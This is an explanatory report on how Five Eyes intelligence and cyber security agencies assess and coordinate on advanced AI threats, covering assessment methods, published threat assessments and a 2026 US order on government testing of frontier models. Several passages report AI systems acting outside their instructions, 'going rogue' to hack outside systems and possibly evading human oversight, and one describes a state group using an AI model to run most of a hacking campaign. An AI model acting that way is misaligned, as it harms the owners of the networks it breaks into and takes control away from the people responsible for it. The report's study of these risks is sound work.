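# How intelligence and cyber security agencies track and coordinate on threats from advanced AI

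## The agencies, their tasks and the threats in question

Several kinds of government agency track advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for national security reasons. Some gather secret information about who is building powerful AI models abroad. Others judge what that information means, defend computer networks against attackers who use AI, or test AI models to find out what they can do. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do much of this work together through an intelligence partnership called the Five Eyes, and most of the public record concerns these five countries.

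The agencies watch frontier AI most closely, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind by the next, so readers need the date of any official statement about "frontier" capabilities. Cyber security officials worry above all about vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. New Zealand's NCSC announced a June 2026 joint statement by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries. The announcement, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), describes frontier AI as able to find and exploit such flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale".

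On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. American documents from the last months of that year therefore use a different name for the same technology.

### Collecting, assessing, defending and testing

Collecting intelligence means obtaining information that somebody wants to keep secret. Signals intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), intercept communications and other electronic signals. Other services, including the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), recruit human sources. Intelligence collection on AI might reveal a foreign laboratory's plans or its orders for computer chips.

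*International Partnerships* (2023), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the British agencies, calls intelligence gathering fragmentary "almost by definition". Analysts then have to fit the diffuse and sometimes unreliable pieces together, a task called assessment. An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgement from incomplete evidence, stated with a likelihood and often with a level of confidence. All five countries have a central body for assessment, although some agencies, such as the CIA, both collect and assess intelligence.

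A cyber security agency tells hospitals, banks and ministries which flaws in their networks to repair, and helps them when someone breaks in. It has to warn others about dangers to be useful, while an intelligence agency keeps quiet about its sources to protect them. This difference explains much of the tension over what agencies publish.

Testing AI models is the newest of the four tasks, and is done mostly by bodies outside the intelligence world. An AI testing institute obtains a model, sets it tasks such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and measures how well it does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. Testers can establish what a model does under their own conditions, but not what a foreign service is doing with a similar model. Intelligence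 agencies may learn about that use without learning how the model performs in tests. The division between testers and defenders has also begun to be less clear. New Zealand's NCSC reported in June 2026 that it had access to frontier models itself and was working with their providers.

| Country | Signals intelligence | Cyber security | Human sources and domestic security | Central assessment | AI testing |
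|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); NSA for national security systems | CIA; Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | National Intelligence Council | CAISI |
| Britain | GCHQ | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | MI6; MI5 | Joint Intelligence Organisation | AI Security Institute |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of CSE | Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) | Intelligence Assessment Secretariat | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
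| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of ASD | Australian Secret Intelligence Service; Australian Security Intelligence Organisation | Office of National Intelligence | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCSB | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service | National Assessments Bureau | NCSC has its own access to models |

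The table leaves out military intelligence, which matters in all five countries. The United States alone has 18 intelligence organisations, known there collectively as the intelligence community. The Director of National Intelligence heads this community and advises the president.

Jay Clayton has been US national intelligence chief since 3 August 2026, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in the Financial Express. On 4 October, Trump also put him in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. Clayton is therefore responsible for neutral intelligence on AI while also helping to shape AI policy,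 which is in tension with the norm that intelligence officers do not argue for particular policies.

### One roof or two

In four of the five countries, the cyber security agency is part of the signals intelligence agency. Britain's NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Canada's centre to CSE, Australia's to ASD and New Zealand's NCSC to the GCSB, where its head, Catriona Robinson, is a deputy director general. These cyber security agencies have their own public identities and some autonomy. Britain's NCSC maintains its own foreign partnerships, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament found that in some countries the NCSC works with a different department from the one GCHQ works with.

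The United States splits the job among several agencies. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, sets security requirements for national security systems, the networks that carry sensitive military and intelligence information. CISA, a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, looks after the country's computer infrastructure more broadly. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates from the White House.

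The split was visible on 2 December 2026, after American AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematics that scrambles data) now in use. The NSA sent an advisory telling agencies that work with national security systems to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director then issued a separate joint statement for everyone else.

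The practical effects of the two designs are partly inferred. Where one organisation both intercepts communications and defends networks, its intelligence staff can pass discoveries directly to the colleagues who write public advice, and one director settles any conflict between exploiting a software flaw and getting it fixed. In the American design, CISA depends on another department for much of its knowledge from intelligence work, but it can deal with companies as a civilian body with no spying mission. The design also affects diplomacy, since an ally's single cyber security agency has at least two American counterparts.

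### How the Five Eyes began and what it is

The partnership grew out of the Second World War. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes NSA records that date British-American collaboration on signals intelligence to 1941. In September 1945 President Truman authorised the army and navy to continue it, and to "extend, modify or discontinue" it as American interests required. The two countries signed what later became known as the UKUSA Agreement on 5 March 1946 (NSA, *UKUSA Agreement Release*). They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Under the 1955 text, the partners by default share all the signals intelligence they gather, and the methods behind it, without waiting for a request.

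Legally, UKUSA is a weaker commitment than the word "alliance" suggests. The historian John Ferris, quoted in Vucetic (2021), calls it "a formal arrangement, but not a national treaty". In his account it is, strictly speaking, a memorandum of understanding between two national groups that coordinated intelligence, and it is non-binding, deniable and could be abolished instantly. Kim and Perlin report that NSA staff who reviewed the exchange with Britain in 1993 concluded that no single document was detailed enough to serve as the agreement. A 1985 NSA review had found that the NSA and its British counterpart divided a significant amount of their work through personal contact, with no written understanding.

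Binding limits come chiefly from each Five Eyes member's own law. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) explains that the country's agencies may share information abroad only if doing so complies with New Zealand law and human rights obligations. The agencies also need a warrant before they ask a partner to do something they could not lawfully do themselves. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee describes long-standing agreements among the five countries to the same effect.

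Members are also free to withhold information and to disagree. Britain's Chief of Defence Intelligence told the committee that analysts in different countries often see the same material and "think about it differently", which he counted as a protection against groupthink. The benefits are uneven. The GCSB, for example, says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat to New Zealand. Cooperation now extends well beyond intercepted signals to fields such as defence and border security, but the default of sharing began as a rule about signals intelligence. The 1955 text does not oblige a member to give its partners access to a private company's AI model.

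### Three threats that need separating

Officials often use the single term "the AI threat" for at least three threats, and the evidence for each is different.

The most familiar threat is hostile use, in which a state, a criminal group or a lone attacker uses AI to do harm. On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee the example of attackers who had used an AI tool in an August 2025 data-extortion operation whose targets included health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Her prepared remarks appear in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

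A separate concern is that a rival state could gain a military, economic or intelligence advantage from its progress in AI, even without an attack. That progress includes stealing or copying models built elsewhere. In the same testimony, Gabbard called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and told senators that it aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030.

The remaining threat comes from AI systems themselves rather than a foreign adversary. They may act outside their instructions, for example by breaking into computers that nobody told them to access. *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report of 5 October carried by ETV Bharat, linked researchers' warnings to cases of AI systems "going rogue and hacking outside systems". Gabbard had touched on this in March, when she spoke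 of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

Existing agencies are better suited to some of these threats than to others. Hostile use is close to what cyber security agencies already handle, and a rival's progress is a conventional intelligence target. Agencies are less suited to dealing with an American company's model that misbehaves in the company's own data centre, because the best evidence is held by the company and perhaps a testing institute, and the law restricts what foreign intelligence agencies may do at home. The categories also overlap. A stolen model can be used as a weapon, and a victim whose network an AI system has entered may not be able to tell at first whether a person sent it.

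### Why the record is partial, and how far to trust it

Secrecy is the obvious reason for the gaps, and it works through several mechanisms. Britain's process is unusually well documented. Before the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament publishes a report, the agencies may ask it to remove passages that would expose their targets, sources, methods or capabilities. They must show the committee that publication would cause damage. If the committee still refuses and the agency believes the harm would be serious, the agency's head must argue the case in person, and the report then goes to the prime minister. Asterisks mark every deletion, even of simple quantities such as the number of Five Eyes signals reports that GCHQ passes to British customers in a typical month.

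An agency that wants to publish may also lack the right to do so. Under originator control, also called the third party rule, whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. A 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain forbids either government to release the other's classified information to a third government without approval. Its text became available only after a lawsuit, as the plaintiffs explain in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). They add that governments have also applied the rule to oversight bodies, so some overseers need a foreign agency's consent to see information held by the agency they oversee.

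Agencies have a further reason to stay silent about AI threats, because a precise warning about a flaw can show attackers how to exploit it. In their joint statement of 2 December 2026, the American agencies did not identify the cryptographic systems at risk, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said that his firm had been briefed on "something" and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details. He did not say who had briefed the firm.

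Among the sources that remain, signed agency documents deserve the most weight, because an institution has agreed on the words and must answer for them. They still need careful reading, because an agency chooses its emphasis for an audience. In its own notice on 2 December, the NSA wrote of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement the same day it agreed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. The two statements are compatible, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a danger can be serious for long-lived secrets and remote for everyday traffic. Reading only one of the documents would have given the wrong impression. Declassified papers deserve the same weight, but they are old. The NSA and GCHQ released the founding UKUSA documents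 only in June 2010, as NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) records.

Next is testimony, in which a named official speaks on the record to legislators, some of whom have seen the classified version. Gabbard told senators in March that her briefing represented the intelligence community's assessment, and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA appeared with her. But in the same remarks she credited President Trump's policies with reducing illegal immigration, so readers have to separate analysis from advocacy sentence by sentence.

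Statements by legislators and other politicians vary more in reliability. A formal committee report whose facts the agencies have checked is nearly as reliable as an agency document, but an individual's remark may be based on a secret briefing, a newspaper, or very little. Even politicians in high office may be uninformed. David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, wrote that he had no idea his country had committed itself to an integrated international electronic network until he read about it in a book.

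Press reports that rely on unnamed officials rank last but still have value. In the Wall Street Journal's account of the December warning, carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, "a U.S. official" said that the NSA was responding to a different discovery from the one Anthropic, a leading AI company, had published earlier that week. The official would not say which companies had made the disclosures. The claim is important, plausible and specific, but an outsider cannot check it. Repetition does not make such claims more reliable, since local and foreign outlets often reprint a single news agency or newspaper text, and five articles may go back to one conversation.

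## How intelligence assessments of AI are made and what the published ones say

Agencies state their views on AI most carefully in formal intelligence assessments. Analysts start with a question, gather evidence, write a draft, consult other agencies and attach a likelihood to their main judgements. Sometimes they also prepare a public version. Most assessments are secret, but the procedure is fairly well known, and understanding it helps readers interpret the few that agencies publish.

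### From a question to a public text

The best-known American assessment is the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to publish under the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on "the most direct, serious threats" to the United States, mainly over the following year. It also covers dangers where early attention "may help head off greater threats in the future", but a risk that is several years away, or that has no foreign government behind it, does not fit well in such a document.

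ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, says analysts must use all the relevant information available to them. When they find an important gap, they should work with intelligence collectors to fill it. Gabbard (2025), in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, told senators that the 2025 assessment drew on secret collection, open sources and information from the private sector. Britain's NCSC lists a similar mix for its assessments, plus academic research. Open sources and private-sector information probably matter more for assessing AI than for assessing a missile programme, because private companies build the leading models and hold most of the knowledge about them.

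The method of drafting is old. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how the CIA's Office of National Estimates, where Kent was deputy head, produced a 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The office prepared a draft from several agencies' written contributions. About twenty specialists then worked through it before the Board of National Estimates took charge of a nearly final text.

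The National Intelligence Council does the equivalent work for the Annual Threat Assessment today. According to the 2025 foreword, the council worked with all the intelligence agencies, the wider government, and "foreign and external partners and experts". The 2026 foreword mentions only the agencies and the wider government. This may be only a change of wording, but if the council did consult fewer outsiders, the loss would matter most in the AI section.

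The agencies do not have to agree, but under the directive analysts should tell readers about significant differences between agencies. In the 2025 assessment's discussion of the origins of COVID-19, for example, ODNI reported the CIA's view that a research-related cause was more likely and then set out the natural-origin hypothesis. That assessment's passage on Chinese AI and the 2026 section on AI show no such disagreement. Either the agencies agreed or their differences did not appear in the public text.

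Producing that text is the last stage and the least documented. ODNI tells readers that the council can provide more in a classified setting but does not describe how officials decide what to leave out. Officials leave out the evidence, among other things. Under the directive, analysts are supposed to identify their sources and describe how good they are, but the AI section of the 2026 assessment cites none, so an outsider cannot tell whether a statement about Chinese AI is based on an intercepted message or a newspaper report.

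The information in the public text can also be weeks old when it is released. The 2024 assessment used information available up to 22 January. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, dates its release to mid-March, about seven weeks later. The gap in 2026 was only four days.

### What "likely" means in numbers

Kent's 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked him what this meant, and Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

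American agencies took decades to settle on a remedy. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main series. The decisive push came after the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which included statements of confidence without explaining them. In 2004, Congress required checks on whether intelligence products expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version gives analysts two sets of seven terms, with each term tied to a range of probabilities. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick", which the NCSC prints in its assessments.

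| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | About 55–75% |
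| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. An American analyst can use "unlikely" for a 45 per cent chance, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility".

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analysts understand the subject. It is separate from likelihood, so someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. An analyst with one doubtful source might call an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgement. Because readers mix the two up, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

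ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) contains two judgements about AI that can be converted to percentages in this way. ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That means a 95 to 99 per cent chance that the strategy exists. ODNI gave no odds that China would succeed. The judgement was safe, since the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

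In its second, more informative judgement, ODNI wrote that China's military "probably" plans to use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks. "Probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent, so ODNI allowed a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the military had no such plan.

The numbers should not be taken too literally. A critic writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that analysts seldom consult the scale when they choose a word. He recalls debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. His evidence is personal experience, but it suggests that the ranges are a more reliable guide to what a word is supposed to mean than to what the writer meant by it.

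### The American assessments of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The three most recent Annual Threat Assessments differ in both their content and where they place AI. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) covers hostile states first, then issues that cross borders, including a short section on "disruptive technology". ODNI judged in the foreword that advances in AI and other fields of science and technology would "probably" combine to produce further significant breakthroughs. The chapter on China is mostly about money and weapons. It reports that a state-owned enterprise had signalled that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries such as AI and advanced chips, and that the military was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems.

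Warnings about AI also extended to elections, including the US presidential election that November. GovConExec's *Intelligence Report Sees Potential Foreign Interference in US Election* highlighted the growing sophistication of China's influence activity, including its use of generative AI, which produces text, images and video. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that the warning about generative AI and the US election also covered Russia and Iran. In testimony quoted by The Cipher Brief, the agency chiefs called the threat from misuse of these tools "particularly potent" because more than 60 elections were taking place.

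In 2025 ODNI reorganized the document by adversary, starting with criminals and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The material on AI moved into the country chapters and became more specific. ODNI described a boom in Chinese generative AI and called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition. It still covered disinformation, reporting that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, and that Russia was making "highly-capable deepfakes" (realistic fake recordings or images of people). ODNI also judged that Moscow probably saw value in trying to influence American elections whether or not it changed the result.

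The 2026 assessment has a separate section on AI, placed before the sections on military, space and cyber threats. In it, ODNI called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and noted that armed forces had already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. ODNI also explained why advanced chips matter and named China as the most capable competitor. Unusually for a list of threats, the section includes a sentence on how AI helps intelligence analysts.

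The section leaves out state-sponsored disinformation, the deepfakes, the fake news anchors and the judgement about the Chinese military's plans for language models. The table of contents has no heading for foreign influence or elections, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment skipped disinformation. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how their major judgements have changed since earlier publications. Neither the foreword nor the AI section does this, so readers cannot tell whether the agencies thought the threat had shrunk, gave it a lower priority or kept it for the classified version. The omission is therefore poor evidence that foreign governments stopped using AI for disinformation.

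The wording about likelihood also changed, though less obviously. In 2025 ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy for AI leadership, but in 2026 it wrote only that China "aims" to take the lead by 2030. The 2026 AI section uses no terms from the directive's likelihood scale. Although AI is more prominent in the 2026 document, ODNI commits itself to less that anyone could later check.

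The written assessment and the testimony also differ. The 2026 cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs without mentioning AI, although the AI section notes that the technology could influence cyber operations. When Gabbard presented the assessment to senators on 18 March, she said that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, according to ODNI's text of her remarks. "Likely" here means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and the written assessment does not include this judgement. A review in The National Interest (2026) gave the cyber analysis a strong grade but criticised ODNI for hedging on specific operations that adversaries were already carrying out.

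### Britain's cyber assessments, and other countries

Britain's NCSC has published two assessments devoted to AI and cyber threats. They are easier to test than the American documents because nearly every judgement has a likelihood and a date.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or access. It broke the forecast down by type of attacker and stage of attack. Novices would gain most in social engineering, from a low starting point, but would get no help in moving between computers inside a network they had entered. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that AI would help highly capable states make better malware. It expected the development of new attack tools to still depend on human expertise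 in the near term.

All of this rested on the stated assumption that no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" would occur in the period. The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative effect on society. Analysts are right to state such an assumption openly, but it would be hard to tell exactly when it had stopped being true.

By May 2025 the emphasis had moved to the use of AI to find flaws in software and build ways to exploit them, which the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged "highly likely" to be the most significant development. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that kept up with the threat and a large number that did not. If defences lagged or stayed as they were, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems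 would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

Other countries' cyber security agencies have reached similar conclusions about the trend. In its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026*, published in October 2024, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that AI was almost certainly lowering the barriers to malicious cyber activity and improving its quality and scale. The Australian Signals Directorate judged in its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25* that AI almost certainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, was more precise, stating in its *Threat Landscape 2025* that by early 2025 AI reportedly supported more than 80 per cent of the phishing-type activity observed worldwide. That figure depends heavily on how investigators identify AI-written text, so the less precise Canadian and Australian judgements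 may be more reliable.

These points of agreement are weaker evidence than they look. The Canadian and Australian agencies share intelligence with Britain, and all three read the same company reports, so their assessments may rest on the same evidence.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Few published AI forecasts are precise enough to check, and the easiest to check is about hardware. In 2024 ODNI reported a projection that China would make 40 per cent of all 28-nanometre chips by 2025, based on the factories it was building. The 2025 assessment put China's share of world capacity for chips of that size and larger at 39.3 per cent. The projection was close, although the two figures measure slightly different things. These older chips are used more in cars and appliances than in advanced AI, and counting factories is easier than judging what software will be able to do.

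The NCSC's main forecast in January 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. In December 2024 it said, in almost the same words, that criminals were using AI to do this. The data-extortion operation of August 2025 that Gabbard described to senators is the kind of attack the NCSC had in mind. The forecast was probably right, but most of the confirmation comes from the NCSC itself, and nobody has published a count that separates the attacks AI caused from those that would have happened anyway. The NCSC had proposed treating growth in the volume and complexity of attacks as evidence that attackers were using AI well. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

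The 2025 forecast about software flaws has held up better. Thirteen months later, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued their joint statement on frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, which suggests that the NCSC had identified the right problem. The 2024 assessment had treated this work mainly as a job for human experts, but little more than two years later AI's ability to do it was the main concern of all five countries.

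The hardest forecast to assess is the NCSC's judgement in May 2025 that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. That was only narrowly consistent with the forecast. Agence France-Presse reported in October 2026 that AI systems had gone "rogue" and hacked outside systems, and those cases are harder to reconcile with it.

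Whether they refute it depends on what counts as "advanced", a word the NCSC did not define. "Unlikely" also left a chance of 25 to 35 per cent, and events with those odds should happen fairly often. The assessment's next claim, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", is easier to refute because the NCSC attached no likelihood to it. The NCSC was thinking of criminals and hostile states that might automate their work, and did not consider an AI system that attacks a network without any attacker having asked it to.

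### How much the assessments say about loss of control

The published assessments contain very little on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. The China chapters of the 2024 and 2025 American assessments describe autonomy as a capability that Beijing wants for its weapons.

The 2026 assessment goes further in two sentences. In one, ODNI wrote that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, which ends a list of military and intelligence uses, ODNI called for "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys such applications widely. Both are closer to advice than assessment. ODNI did not estimate how likely a loss of control is or when it might happen, and it described no incident. Gabbard's remark to senators about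 machines that might act against Americans' interests was stronger in tone, but she gave no probability either.

Neither of the NCSC's assessments discusses the subject. The 2024 assessment comes closest in its assumption about transformative AI, which set aside the most powerful systems so that the analysts could concentrate on human attackers. The 2025 assessment has a section on the security of AI systems, but the danger it describes is an attacker taking over a company's AI tool and using it to reach other systems. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely", which means it put the chance of a development it could not describe at 55 to 75 per cent.

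In the clearest statement by an intelligence chief, MI5 director general Ken McCallum said in an October 2025 speech that his service had to examine possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He stressed that he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario, and he did not estimate how likely these risks were. His remarks show that a domestic security service considered loss of control part of its work, which the NCSC's publications do not show.

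Much of the silence follows from the questions the agencies set out to answer. ODNI had to cover threats over roughly the next year. The NCSC covered only the use of AI in cyber intrusion and excluded even influence operations. Intelligence agencies may also have had little evidence of their own to add. Their silence doesn't prove that they are secretly alarmed, nor does it mean they judged the risk to be small. They have words for things they think improbable, and the NCSC used "unlikely" and "remote chance" freely about other matters.

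Directive 203 gives outsiders fair grounds for criticising ODNI's public assessment. Analysts are supposed to consider alternatives when an improbable event would have very serious results, and they should not avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong. An AI system escaping human control is such an event. American analysts may have assessed that possibility in secret, but in the public version ODNI said that keeping control was essential and did not say how likely it thought a loss of control was.

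## How agencies get access to frontier models and test them

Finding out what an AI model can do requires running it. To run the leading models, governments usually need the owner's cooperation or at least a subscription.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" can mean several things. Agency staff may use a model through a service the company controls, or the agency may install a copy on its own computers. The agency may also receive a model solely to test the security of classified networks.

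Testers also want access to a model before its release and a version with reduced safeguards, neither of which ordinary customers get. Early access gives them a chance to have weaknesses the model can exploit fixed before it is released. Reduced safeguards matter because commercial models usually refuse requests to break into a computer, and testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the skill or is blocked from using it.

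### The civilian route through CAISI

In the United States, this kind of testing began in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal. CAISI said that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards.

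The agreements also let CAISI test in classified environments. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, explains that evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. Intelligence agencies may therefore have had a route to unreleased models through a civilian institute before the president gave them their own route. How much they used it is not public.

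The figure of 40 is hard to interpret, because an evaluation can be an afternoon of automated questions or several weeks of work. CAISI is also small. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Gold (2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. She thought the new agreements might ease the shortage. Microsoft, for example, said it would develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists. That helps a small institute, but it also means that a company takes part in designing the tests of its own models.

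CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a separate testing platform in July. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas. Keeping test material private is valuable because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and a model trained on the test questions will score higher than its actual ability warrants.

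### How the NSA came to have the deciding role

The agreements of May 2026 followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the company delayed the model's release and shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before attackers learned of them.

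The Washington Post reported in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who in government should test such models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. People familiar with the plans told Nextgov/FCW that the NSA would probably have a key role and might run classified tests before models were released. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence. He also wanted the Commerce Department to take part.

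The accounts of the dispute come from unnamed sources, and the NSA referred questions to the White House, which dismissed talk of an order as speculation. The drafting history is better documented. On 21 May President Trump abandoned a draft order hours before he was due to sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

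Twelve days later he signed a text that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes as nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the abandoned draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

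David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led opposition to the first version, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Adding Commerce looks like a concession to the losing side of the dispute, although no official has described it that way.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing. Trump gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director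 of NIST.

Their main task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities matter, so a model would not be covered just because it could help somebody make a biological weapon or tended to slip out of its operators' control.

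The director of the NSA makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department, which has a named role in designing the system, is not listed among those consulted.

The wording is slightly ambiguous. "Such a determination" follows a clause about the threshold, so the director may have authority over the threshold, individual models, or both. Defense One reads it as referring to individual models, while Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the NSA as setting the threshold. Either way, the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision about a commercial product.

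Developers can volunteer for three things under the order, and each is separate from the designation itself.

| Step | Who acts | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the final determination by the NSA director | No |
| Designating a model as covered | NSA director | No |
| Asking whether a model still in development is covered | Developer | Yes |
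| Giving the government early access for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes |
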